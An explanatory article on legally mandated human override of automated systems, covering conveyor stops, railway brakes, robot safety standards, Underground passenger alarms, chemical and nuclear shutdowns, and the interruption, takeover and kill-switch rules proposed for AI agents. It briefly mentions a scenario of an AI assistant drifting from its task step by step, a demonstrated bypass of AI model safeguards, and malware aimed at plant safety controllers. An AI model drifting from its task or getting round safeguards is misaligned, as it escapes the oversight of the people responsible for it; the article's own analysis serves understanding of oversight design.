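# Mandated human override and interruption in automated systems

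## What an override requirement asks for

A human override is an action that makes a person's command take precedence over what an automated system is doing. Laws and technical standards require some means of override on factory machines, trains, chemical plants, aircraft and trading systems, and lawmakers have begun to require it for artificial intelligence. The requirement is often only a sentence or two about a button or a procedure, but much else has to be in place for the override to work. This is easiest to see on a machine with one moving part.

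Suppose a belt in a parcel warehouse carries boxes to a sorting machine. A worker reaches across to straighten a label, and a roller catches his sleeve. The belt keeps running because its controls can't distinguish a sleeve from a box. A colleague sees it from four metres away. What happens to his arm depends on whether there is a stop button near her, whether it stops this belt or only the sorter, and whether she may press it on her first day or believes she needs to ask the shift leader. It also depends on whether the roller releases him when the belt stops, and whether somebody in a control room who sees a stalled line and a growing pile of boxes can restart the belt from there. Nobody will work this out in the few seconds available, so the override requirement has to specify these things in advance.

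### The terms

An emergency stop halts a machine to avert or reduce harm. *Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard from the international standards body ISO, requires that a single human action start it, so the stop cannot depend on a menu, a password or a second person's consent. It must override every other function of the machine in every operating mode without impairing other protective functions. For example, it must not disable a mechanism for freeing a worker's trapped arm. The design should also let people use the stop without having to think about what else it will do.

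Disengagement means switching an automatic function off so that control returns to a person. A pilot who disengages an autopilot is flying the aircraft a moment later. (ISO uses the same word for unlatching a stop button after someone has pressed it, which is close to the opposite event, a first step towards running the machine again.)

A kill switch is a control that immediately halts a software system or cancels its pending actions. In finance, the term refers more narrowly to a control that cancels a firm's unexecuted orders. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping sound like a matter of building a reliable switch, when much of the difficulty lies in deciding who may use it, on what grounds, and who is responsible if a stop fails or comes too late.

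A safe state is a condition in which a halted system causes no further harm and people can leave it. Even a conveyor isn't necessarily safe once its motor stops, because a loaded belt on a slope may run backwards. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, addresses a version of this problem in its cargo-handling rules, which require conveyor brakes that are held open by power to engage automatically if the power fails or the operator returns the control to "stop".

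An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, with limited supervision, by using tools such as code, browsers and accounts. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes agents as consisting of at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. Perez explains that a model instructed to send an email only outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends it. Someone can therefore prevent the email by acting on the program, for instance by revoking its access to the account, whatever the model outputs.

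### Approving, halting and taking over

A person can approve an action before a system takes it, halt the system while it runs, or take over its task. Rules often treat these as one thing, called human oversight, but a system can offer any one of them without the others.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agentic systems and distinguished interruption, takeover and approval. Interruption lets the user pause or stop the agent at any point. Takeover lets the user assume control of the agent's environment, such as its browser, or of particular steps in its work. Approval belongs to the rules a user can set about when the agent must ask first. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with agents, makes a similar distinction. It classes pausing or stopping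 an agent mid-run as real-time monitoring, separate from the limits developers set beforehand, the plans they draft with the agent, and their review of the finished work.

Approval works on one proposed step at a time. A manager's authorisation to run a conveyor belt at six in the morning does not protect a worker whose sleeve catches in it at ten. With agents, the gap between approvals tends to widen because people cannot approve every action in a long chain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes this problem and recommends human decisions at defined points, which developers and deployers would match to the risk and reversibility of the action. Between those points the agent runs on its own, and a halt is the only one of these powers that a bystander could use. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent asks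 for approval only after it has done something irreversible, the person is notified but has no control over the outcome.

Taking over an automated system requires more skill than halting it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, illustrates this with a car that parks itself. A driver who sees a group of preschoolers approaching can pause the manoeuvre and let it resume when they have passed. A driver who sees the car about to roll onto the bare soil around a tree may have to take the wheel and park it herself. Pausing requires attention and one decision about when to resume, while taking over requires the ability to drive and a grasp of where the car is at that moment. A rule that relies on takeover therefore assumes a person who can do the job at the speed it requires. The colleague in the warehouse, for example,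 can stop the belt but could not move the boxes at its pace.

Herrmann also argues that people tend to avoid a stop button and let the process run when stopping is disruptive and restarting is awkward. He describes truck drivers who switch off an automatic braking assistant because it brakes when cars cut in from a slip road, and who then forget to switch it back on. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it resumes and signals that it has done so. He argues from examples and offers no measurements, so his argument doesn't establish how often people avoid the button for this reason. Still, it gives people drafting a rule a reason to consider what happens after the stop.

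In observed operation, people can see what a system does, live or in records, but may be unable to halt it in time. In interruptible operation, a person with access and authority can halt or redirect the system before the harm is complete and bring it to a safe state.

### Five questions

Every override rule specifies or leaves open five things: what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, what state the halt leaves the system in, and who may restart it. Conveyor rules are convenient examples because legislators and regulators have had to address these points for real belts.

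The Washington Administrative Code's *Provide emergency stops on conveyors* (2015) requires each conveyor to have its own stopping device, which must control that conveyor directly and stop it without anyone having to stop other equipment. Under this rule, the colleague in the warehouse would know that she was not pressing the button for the sorter. It is much harder to identify what to stop with an agent, because instructions the model has already issued may run to completion elsewhere after it is halted.

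The same rule can extend control of the stop to the person in danger. Where someone could fall onto a conveyor that feeds a saw or a chipper, the employer must either put the stop within reach of a person sitting on the belt or keep it under the continuous control of an operator who has a full view and cannot fall in. A similar federal mining rule, FindLaw's *Unguarded conveyors with adjacent travelways* (2025), requires a mine with an unguarded belt beside a walkway to install either railings or stop devices that a person falling on or against the belt can readily use. Both rules determine who can stop the belt mainly by where the stop is placed, and placement can also shut people out. Perez imagines an agent in charge of a connected oven that overheats while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. The login requirement would keep the child from stopping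 the oven, even though no one had decided that it should.

In the sleeve example, the evidence is whatever the colleague sees. ISO insists that pressing the button should require no deliberation, which suits a hazard of that kind. Other hazards can be detected only with instruments, so the rule has to name a trigger, meaning the evidence or measured condition that justifies or starts a halt. In a chemical plant, this may be a threshold in a technical standard. Both approaches can fail with an agent. In one of Perez's scenarios, an ordinary assistant drifts from its assigned task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step would justify stopping it and the problem is visible only when the steps are viewed together.

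The state a system should be in after a halt is almost trivial to specify for a conveyor belt, which should be stationary, with its brakes on and nobody caught in the roller. Even so, ISO requires that the stop create no additional hazards, and it allows a predetermined shutdown sequence for machines that need one. Feng and colleagues ask whether an agent should abort immediately or finish its current step, and how its designers should provide for rolling back its recent actions. An agent stopped halfway through moving files between accounts could leave them in both or in neither. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act does not define the phrase.

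Conveyor rules restrict how a stopped belt can be restarted. The US construction rule, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, forbids restarting a belt until someone has reset the particular switch that stopped it, and requires an audible warning immediately before any start. Washington requires a manual reset and prohibits overriding the stopping device from another location. ISO adds that the reset must not itself start the machine, so releasing the button and starting the belt are separate acts. Together, these provisions prevent a person in the control room from restarting the belt until someone has gone to the button, which in a well-designed warehouse is where the arm is. Washington's rule relies on someone making this trip, but does not specify who may perform the reset.

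Perez divides the same subject into four dimensions. "Technical affordances" are the forms of interruption that are materially possible, including what can be stopped, at which point, how quickly, and with what risk of collateral harm. "Interruption authority" is the power to stop something, along with the conditions on that power and the procedure for contesting its use. "Epistemic triggers" are the signals or evidence sufficient to justify a stop. "Epistemic standing" concerns whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence, such as whether a bystander's counts as well as an expert's.

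The five questions map unevenly onto Perez's four dimensions. What can be stopped falls under technical affordances, and who may stop it falls under interruption authority. The question about evidence covers both triggers and standing, which Perez rightly separates because a rule may define the danger precisely yet accept evidence of it only from the operator. The state after the halt falls partly under technical affordances, which include collateral harm. Restarting has no dimension of its own, but Perez says lawmakers must fit the conditions for it to the four dimensions. He complains at length that AI law neglects these conditions, and asking directly about what happens after a halt makes that gap easier to see.

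His own worked example is a dispute over two AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic was able to withdraw access, but the parties disagreed about nearly everything else. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, while Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known and that nobody had shown any harm. This dispute about the trigger also raised the questions of whether a company or the state should hold such authority, and whose judgement of the models' safety should be final. Service returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the bypass. The restart therefore depended on evidence, although no statute required this.

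### Three kinds of legal duty

A law can require someone to build in a way to stop a system, require an operator to use it, or empower a regulator to order a halt. Perez sorts AI legislation along these lines, and the distinction applies equally well to warehouses. Washington's conveyor rule is of the first kind, since it requires employers to provide a stopping device but doesn't require workers to use it.

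For the other two, Perez cites Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026. The law imposes a duty to use the means of stopping: after a serious incident, developers and providers must take technical measures to rectify, suspend or recall the system. It also creates a public power, since the competent state agency may require a suspension or recall. Some public powers work only through a court. A US federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger, such as a belt with no working stop, cannot close the site on the spot; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a district court for an order.

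One bill in the US Congress would combine the first and third kinds of duty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue rules obliging certain AI developers to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce outputs), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. According to the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the Secretary could also order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill had not become law when Perez wrote in October 2026.

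The pairing makes sense because each kind of duty is weak alone. If the law requires only that a means of stopping exist, a working button may go unused because everyone near it is waiting for somebody else to decide. A duty on the operator to stop may depend on the operator's view of whether the danger is real, and the operator usually loses money by stopping. A regulator's power is limited by what the system can technically do. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

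## Emergency stops on machines and trains

### The first railway duties

The earliest British duty of this kind gave passengers a way to alert a train's crew, who decided what to do, but no way to stop the train themselves. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868*, in the Irish Statute Book, required trains that ran more than twenty miles without stopping to have an "efficient means of communication" approved by the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railways. A company that failed to comply risked a penalty of up to ten pounds each time, and a passenger who used the device without good reason committed an offence.

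Even a willing crew could have trouble stopping the train. The Board favoured automatic continuous brakes, which act along the whole train from one control and apply themselves if the connection breaks. For years it could only recommend them. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, an MP pointed out in June 1889 that the Board's inspectors had urged automatic brakes since 1877, in reports on many hundreds of accidents.

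He was speaking six days after a collision near Armagh, in Ireland. An excursion train had stalled on a hill, and its crew uncoupled the rear carriages so the engine could pull the front ones onward. The brake depended on suction from the engine, so uncoupling disabled it on the carriages left behind. Those carriages ran back down the hill into the next train, and about 80 people died.

Eleven weeks later, on 30 August, Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which allowed the Board to order companies to fit passenger trains with continuous brakes that both the driver and the guards could apply. The brake had to apply itself if anything interrupted its action along the train, so carriages that came loose on a hill would brake automatically. The act also required crews to use the brake in daily working. This is a sensible rule for any emergency device, because a crew that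 uses a brake at every station soon finds out if it doesn't work.

Compliance took years. In September 1893 the Board's president, Anthony Mundella, told the Commons that several trains of the Highland Railway still lacked automatic continuous brakes. Hansard records that the Board had granted the company's request to extend its deadline from August to the end of December.

In the same year the US Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer, in words that Perez quotes, "can control its speed". Until then, brakemen had slowed long American trains by turning hand brakes on separate cars. Continuous brakes let the engineer alone stop the whole train.

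### Robots and the people near them

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, died in January 1979 when a one-ton robot that retrieved parts from storage struck his head. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) says that workers had judged the robot too slow and asked him to climb into the rack to help, but HowStuffWorks reports that the system was giving false stock readings and that he had gone up to count the castings. The robot kept working for 30 minutes before his colleagues found him. His family sued, claiming that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay them $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*.

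Two years later, Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, died while checking a malfunctioning robot. IFLScience reports that he had jumped over a chain fence and seems to have switched the robot on by accident.

An emergency stop button probably would not have saved either man, because Williams died instantly with nobody watching and Urada was already inside the barrier when the arm moved. A gate or sensor that cut the power whenever someone entered the robot's working area might have saved both. A US industry standard for robots, ANSI/RIA R15.06, appeared in 1986, and OSHA (1987) referred employers to it in its robot safety guidelines.

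ISO drew the same distinction when it standardised the emergency stop. In the first edition of its standard, ISO (1996) called the stop a "backup measure" and barred designers from using it as a substitute for guards. The current edition, ISO 13850 of 2015, calls it a complementary measure. In a note, ISO adds that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up, which reportedly killed Urada.

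### From pressing the button to restarting

The main rules of ISO 13850 are easiest to follow in the order a worker would encounter them. Suppose a technician is adjusting a robot when its arm swings towards a colleague.

The emergency stop must work during maintenance as well as production, and by default it covers the whole machine. Designers may divide a production line into sections with separate stops if halting everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Each button must then show which section it controls, so that technicians don't stop the wrong one.

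Pressing the emergency stop once overrides whatever the robot is doing, and the hazardous movement must end without further action by the operator. The stop does not always cut power to everything. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which grips a workpiece by magnetism. If the chuck lost power, it could release a heavy piece of metal while people were standing nearby.

The button then stays latched, and until it is unlatched, no start command from anywhere may restart the operations it stopped. The manufacturer's instructions must require an inspection of the machine before anyone unlatches the button. As on a conveyor, unlatching the button does not restart the machine.

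One weakness in this scheme has lasted for decades. Technicians often program robots with a portable control unit that carries its own stop button, and on some models they can unplug it. The unit on the bench then has a red button that does nothing. ISO warned in 1996 about confusing active and inactive controls of this kind. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), a standard for the buttons themselves, now includes requirements for illuminated ones that change colour to show whether they are active. (IEC is ISO's counterpart for electrical equipment.)

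### Stop categories

Keeping the power on while a machine slows down is sometimes safer than cutting it immediately. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to rest under control, then removes it. Category 2 stops the machine in the same way but leaves the power available afterwards.

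According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from the manual for one of the company's robot arms, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it stands still. Category 1 is therefore safer in one respect for someone who has chosen where to stand based on the robot's usual path. But it relies on the control system to carry out the stop, and a fault in that system may be the reason for stopping. Universal Robots uses category 0 for faults in the safety-related parts of the controls.

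Designers choose between category 0 and category 1 for an emergency stop based on a risk assessment. Category 2 isn't allowed, probably because it leaves power available, so the machine could move again if its controls fail while the people around it believe they have stopped it. Category 2 is useful for routine pauses, such as holding an arm in position while a worker loads a part. Chemical plants use much more elaborate controlled stops, with shutdown sequences in many stages.

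### How far away the danger must be

Stopping always takes time, and a person can keep moving towards the hazard while the machine slows. Where a light curtain or a laser scanner starts the stop, the designer therefore has to place it far enough from the hazard for the machine to stop first. Engineers long calculated this distance with a formula from the 2010 edition of another ISO standard, ISO 13855:

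S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the sensor and the hazard. K is the speed at which a person approaches, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the time from when the sensor reacts until the danger has ended, including any delay in the electronics. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before being detected. If T is half a second, a walking person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres in that time, so the sensor must be at least 0.8 metres plus C from the hazard.

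ISO's current edition, published in 2024, changes the formula to S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. The reaching distance, D<sub>DS</sub>, replaces C, and Z covers supplements for factors such as measurement error.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German statutory accident insurers, gives an example of a camera system monitoring the space around a robot that stops in 0.3 seconds. The example allows 50 millimetres for error in locating the person and adds the size of the smallest object the system reliably detects. The last column below applies the same allowances to a robot that takes 0.5 seconds to stop.

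| Smallest object reliably detected | Reaching distance | Separation if the stop takes 0.3 s | Separation if the stop takes 0.5 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 mm | 388 mm | 973 mm | 1,293 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm | 1,770 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm | 1,900 mm |

The extra 0.2 seconds adds 320 millimetres in every row. The step from 55 to 70 millimetres adds even more, because a system that detects only objects of 70 millimetres or larger may miss an arm. The designer then has to assume that a person could reach in at full arm's length before the system reacts.

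These distances protect people who behave as the standard assumes. ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies to people aged 14 and over. DGUV also reports that some operators keep well clear of the monitored zone, while others accept tripping it now and then as long as their output hardly suffers.

The formula has no term for a human decision because a sensor starts the stop in this case. If a colleague needed two seconds to notice the danger and reach a button, a person walking towards the machine would cover another 3.2 metres. Few factories could leave that much extra room around every robot, which is a practical reason for ISO to treat the button as a backup.

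### Machines that move without a driver

For autonomous mobile machinery, the EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, requires, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. The function must also alert the supervisor to dangers that call for intervention, and the machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. Like the self-applying brake of 1889, this last rule brings the machine to a halt when control is lost. It also gives employers a reason to maintain the supervisor's connection.

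The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Cristal Standards (2025), a seller of technical standards. Until then, a directive from 2006 governs emergency stops on new machinery in the EU. AIplusInfo reports that the Regulation also creates a high-risk category for machinery with AI-enabled safety functions. A camera system that uses a trained model to recognise people, and stops a vehicle when it finds one in the way, would perform such a function.

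### The passenger alarm

ISO's rule that nobody should have to think through the effects before pressing a stop works when designers can make stopping safe wherever the machine is. That is harder on trains, because a train with smoke in one carriage may be much more dangerous in a tunnel than at the next platform. British passenger alarms have changed accordingly. The law of 1868 required only a means of communication, but by 1933 a passenger could stop a train directly. Perez quotes the notice beside the handle from a rule book of that year, which read "to stop train pull handle" and gave a £5 penalty for improper use. On current trains, when a passenger operates an alarm between stations, it alerts the driver, who can stop at once or carry on to a place where people can get out safely.

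The driver's discretion is clearly justified, but it means that passengers who pull the handle may see nothing happen and have to rely on someone to tell them that the alarm got through. Passengers on a London Underground train in August 2013 quickly lost confidence when nobody told them, although their alarm did stop the train.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) reconstructs the incident almost second by second. On Central line trains, the passenger alarm applied the emergency brake if any part of the train was beside a platform. Otherwise the train continued automatically to the next station, on the principle that staff can best deal with an emergency there. As a crowded train was leaving Holland Park, smoke and a burning smell entered the carriages, and a passenger pulled the alarm handle. The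 train stopped after about five metres, with part of its front car in the tunnel and the rest beside the platform.

The driver used an intercom to ask what was wrong. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they were shouting about a fight. A line controller had already received a report of a burning smell from the previous station, but nobody told the driver when he called the control room 47 seconds after the stop. He left his cab to investigate on foot. Passengers in other carriages heard no announcement, saw no staff and could not open the doors. About 100 seconds after the train stopped, the first passenger climbed out between two carriages, and about a dozen others followed, including children. A member of staff opened one set of doors after about three minutes, and the driver opened the rest just under a minute later. Nobody reported an injury.

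The driver was following the rules when he kept the doors shut. Part of the train was in a tunnel, so he had to investigate before opening them, because a passenger who stepped out on the wrong side could have touched a live rail. If the train had stopped a few metres further back, he could have opened every door at once. The alarm rule and the door rule each have a good reason behind them, but following both left the passengers in a halted train without a quick way out.

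The smoke came from an electrical fault in a motor, and the train was not on fire. Smoke alone doesn't seem to explain the panic. The investigators mention an incident at South Kensington station three months later, when passengers reportedly stayed calm despite heavier smoke. The comparison is loose, since the two groups were in different situations, but it supports the investigators' view that the lack of a visible response mattered. They also found that the driver had too little training and experience with several alarms at once. He had handled five activations since 2009, each reportedly involving a single handle, but at Holland Park passengers set off seven alarms in almost three minutes.

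The investigators recommended a review of the alarm's design on these trains. London Underground carried one out and proposed no further action, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Recommendation(s) Status*. In May 2023 an alarm stopped a smoky train as it left Clapham Common, with two cars in the tunnel and four beside the platform. The Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) records that the doors again stayed closed, and this time about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out. The chief inspector of rail accidents said that staff training had used Holland Park as an example for several years. Perez notes that the investigators considered the failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park a possible underlying factor in the second incident.

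### Keeping a stopped train safe

The halt at Holland Park also left another train stuck in the tunnel behind. Modern signals protect a stationary train from the one following it, but for much of railway history a crew member sometimes had to go back on foot to warn the next driver, who could not yet see the stopped train. Perez describes a Metropolitan Railway rule of 1898 that required the rear guard of a train stopped on the line to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and clip small explosive charges to the rail along the way. A driver who set one off had to stop and then proceed with caution. He had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

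A stopped train must also stay where it is. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above Lac-Mégantic. According to Perez, the engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as the railway's instructions directed. With no locomotive running, the air brakes lost pressure, and just before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

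Shutting down the burning locomotive removed part of what was holding the train on the hill, though it would have been a reasonable emergency stop for a locomotive on its own. By contrast, the conveyor brakes that OSHA requires for cargo handling engage when the power fails. Enough hand brakes would have given the train similar protection, because they need no power to stay on.

Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped. Transport Canada ordered railways to protect unattended locomotives on main track and sidings from unauthorised entry and to remove their reversers, the handles that set the direction of travel. It also barred railways from leaving a locomotive unattended on main track while it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. The US Federal Railroad Administration issued a similar emergency order.

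## Shutting down plants that are dangerous to stop abruptly

The train at Lac-Mégantic rolled away because its brakes depended on a locomotive that firefighters had good reason to shut down. A chemical plant has many similar dependencies. Pumps carry heat away from a reaction and stirrers keep the mixture even, and most of them run on electricity. If someone cuts the power to a reactor during a reaction that gives off heat, the cooling stops but the reaction continues. The mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and releases more heat. Eventually a relief valve opens or the vessel bursts, and the contents escape.

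An ill-timed stop contributed to the disaster at Seveso, in northern Italy, in July 1976. Workers halted a batch for the weekend before it had finished and left the hot mixture unstirred in the reactor. Hours later the mixture overheated, a safety disc burst, and a cloud containing the highly toxic compound dioxin drifted over the surrounding towns.

A safer way to stop such a reactor is to cut off its feed, keep the cooling and stirring on until the reaction has died down, lower the pressure, and then switch off the pumps. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. It resembles a category 1 stop on a robot arm, in which the arm keeps its power until it has come to rest, but a sequenced shutdown may take hours and occupy several people. US law allows for this even in an emergency. Perez notes that when a court halts work at an imminently dangerous site, its order may not exclude the people who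 have to shut the site down "in a safe and orderly manner".

### Safety instrumented systems

Engineers design the shutdown sequence in advance, because nobody can work it out while a vessel is overheating. They also surround the process with several layers of protection. Perez lists these layers as the operator's response to an alarm, an automatic shutdown, relief valves and physical containment. The automatic layer is a safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves. IEC 61511 is the international standard for these systems in the process industries.

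Suppose such a system protects a reactor from excessive pressure. Sensors measure the pressure, and the logic unit closes a valve on the feed pipe when the pressure passes a limit. Engineers often fit three sensors and set the logic unit to act when at least two read above the limit, so that one faulty sensor can neither shut the plant down nor prevent a shutdown.

Compressed air holds the valve open against a spring, and an electric current keeps the air in. When the logic unit cuts the current, the air escapes and the spring shuts the valve. A broken wire, a power cut or a leaking air line has the same effect, so these faults bring the reactor towards its safe state. According to Perez, this arrangement is common practice, though IEC 61511 does not require it. Some valves, such as those that supply cooling water, should usually spring open instead when they lose power.

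The standard also covers how reliably the system must work. Say that the pressure in this reactor would become dangerous about once every ten years if nothing intervened, and that the system fails on 0.005 of the occasions when the plant needs it, or one in 200. The expected rate of unprotected events is then:

0.1 per year × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year

That is one event in about 2,000 years. A company with 100 such reactors should still expect one roughly every 20 years.

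The figure of 0.005 depends heavily on testing. A shutdown valve may sit open for years, and if it rusts in place, nobody finds out until someone tests it or it has to close. If hidden faults arise at a rate λ per year and technicians test the system every T years, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. With one hidden fault per century and a test every year, this is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005. Testing every two years instead doubles the probability to 0.01 and reduces the 2,000 years to 1,000.

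The multiplication also assumes that whatever raises the pressure doesn't also disable the system. The California Department of Industrial Relations' refinery rule, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, lets refineries count safeguards as independent layers only if they are independent of the initiating fault and of one another. An alarm and an automatic shutdown that share a pressure sensor would fail this test, because a sensor fault could disable both.

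An attacker can deliberately break the assumption. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it accidentally made the controllers shut the plant down.

### The disasters behind the rules

An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974 and led to Britain's rules on major industrial hazards. The release at Seveso two years later led to the European Seveso Directive of 1982. In December 1984, methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide insecticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates such accidents, notes in *Chemical Safety Board Uncovers Flaws at the DuPont Insecticide Plant* that many consider Bhopal the worst industrial accident in history. European legislators replaced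 the Seveso Directive in 1996 and have since revised it again.

The main US rule is OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), which is meant to protect employees from chemical accidents. It requires employers to analyse the hazards of each process, write down how to operate it and how to shut it down in an emergency, and maintain the shutdown equipment.

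These regimes also give governments different powers to close a plant. The Seveso Directive requires member states to prohibit the operation of a site whose safety measures are seriously deficient. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order for up to 60 days if going to court is impracticable, while OSHA needs a court order. Officials can use these powers to close a badly run plant, but they are unlikely to arrive in time to stop an overheating reactor, so that decision falls to someone on the site.

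### Who may order a shutdown

US process safety law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Operating procedures*, also requires written procedures to state the conditions that call for a shutdown. This gives far fewer people the authority to stop a plant than a conveyor, where the rules try to put a button within everyone's reach. The restriction makes sense when a badly executed stop can itself release the chemicals.

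A maintenance worker or contractor may be the first to see a leak. Federal law lets these workers refuse a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, a right the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Refusing the task makes the worker safer but does not shut down the leaking unit.

California tried to close this gap after a pipe failed at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in August 2012. The resulting fire endangered 19 workers, and about 15,000 residents sought medical attention (Wilson, 2020, *California's Revised Safety Regulations for Oil Refineries*). The refinery rule that followed took effect in October 2017. It entitles every employee, including contractors' employees, to recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit, and guarantees that operator the authority to order one.

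The employer must document both recommendations and shutdowns, so there is a record when an operator ignores a warning, although the clause doesn't require the operator to explain why. The guarantee to the operator may matter just as much, because shutting down a refinery unit is expensive, and an operator who has to call a manager first could lose the minutes in which a controlled shutdown was still possible.

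There is little evidence on how well this works. California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) reports that refineries have made significant safety improvements since they came into compliance with the rule, but that serious upsets continue. The rule also introduced many other duties, including hazard analysis and the study of human error, so the improvement can't be attributed to the shutdown clause.

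### Misread alarms at La Porte

The authority to stop a plant is of little use if nobody on shift recognises the danger. At DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, workers had spent several days trying to clear blocked piping outside a manufacturing building. At 2:51 on the morning of 15 November 2014, alarms began to indicate high pressure in equipment inside the building. Liquid that the staff believed to be mostly water often collected in the vent pipes and caused high pressure. They assumed this had happened again, and two workers went to drain the pipes.

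The pressure actually came from the clearing work, which had sent liquid methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical, into the pipes. When a worker opened the drain valves, the liquid poured out and vaporised. CSB (2019) puts the release at nearly 24,000 pounds. One of the two workers made a distress call, but neither got out of the poorly ventilated building. Four colleagues went in to help, and two of them also died.

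The alarms correctly indicated high pressure, but high pressure had a familiar and harmless explanation, and the usual remedy for it was the worst thing anyone could have done. A right to recommend a shutdown would probably not have helped, because nobody thought a shutdown was needed. CSB blamed a flawed engineering design and a lack of adequate safeguards. It also found that the plant's bonus scheme may have discouraged workers from reporting incidents and near misses. Such reports are a company's best chance of learning that people have got used to an alarm. Yet CSB had earlier described the plant as a former leader in safer design that had made changes after Bhopal.

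### Tripping a nuclear reactor

Nuclear operators can stop a chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons. This is called a trip, or scram. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in the United States, electric power holds the rods above the core, and opening a pair of circuit breakers lets them drop. Cutting power to the rods is therefore safe, but the cooling pumps still need power because the radioactive products of fission keep producing heat, known as decay heat. A reactor that generates 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still gives off roughly 200 megawatts just after a trip, enough to melt the core if cooling fails. The trip is only the first stage of the shutdown, and cooling must continue long afterwards.

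Instruments normally shut down the reactor automatically, but US regulators have long expected plants to have a manual means too. Atomic Energy Commission guidance explained how plants could comply with a 1971 engineering standard that requires manual controls for starting each protective action and requires those controls to withstand any single failure. A 1991 standard cited by the agency's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, requires such controls in the control room, along with the means to keep the plant under safe control afterwards.

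On 25 February 1983, while operators were starting up Unit 1 at the Salem plant in New Jersey, the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, according to NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983).

The manual trip worked because it also used a part of the breakers that the automatic trip did not. Each breaker had one device that opened it when a coil lost power and another that opened it when a coil received power. The automatic signal reached only the first device, while the manual signal reached both. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to wear and improper maintenance of the first device. That device should have been fail-safe, but it had jammed, so the breakers were opened by the device that needed electricity. Having two breakers didn't help because the same neglect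 had affected both.

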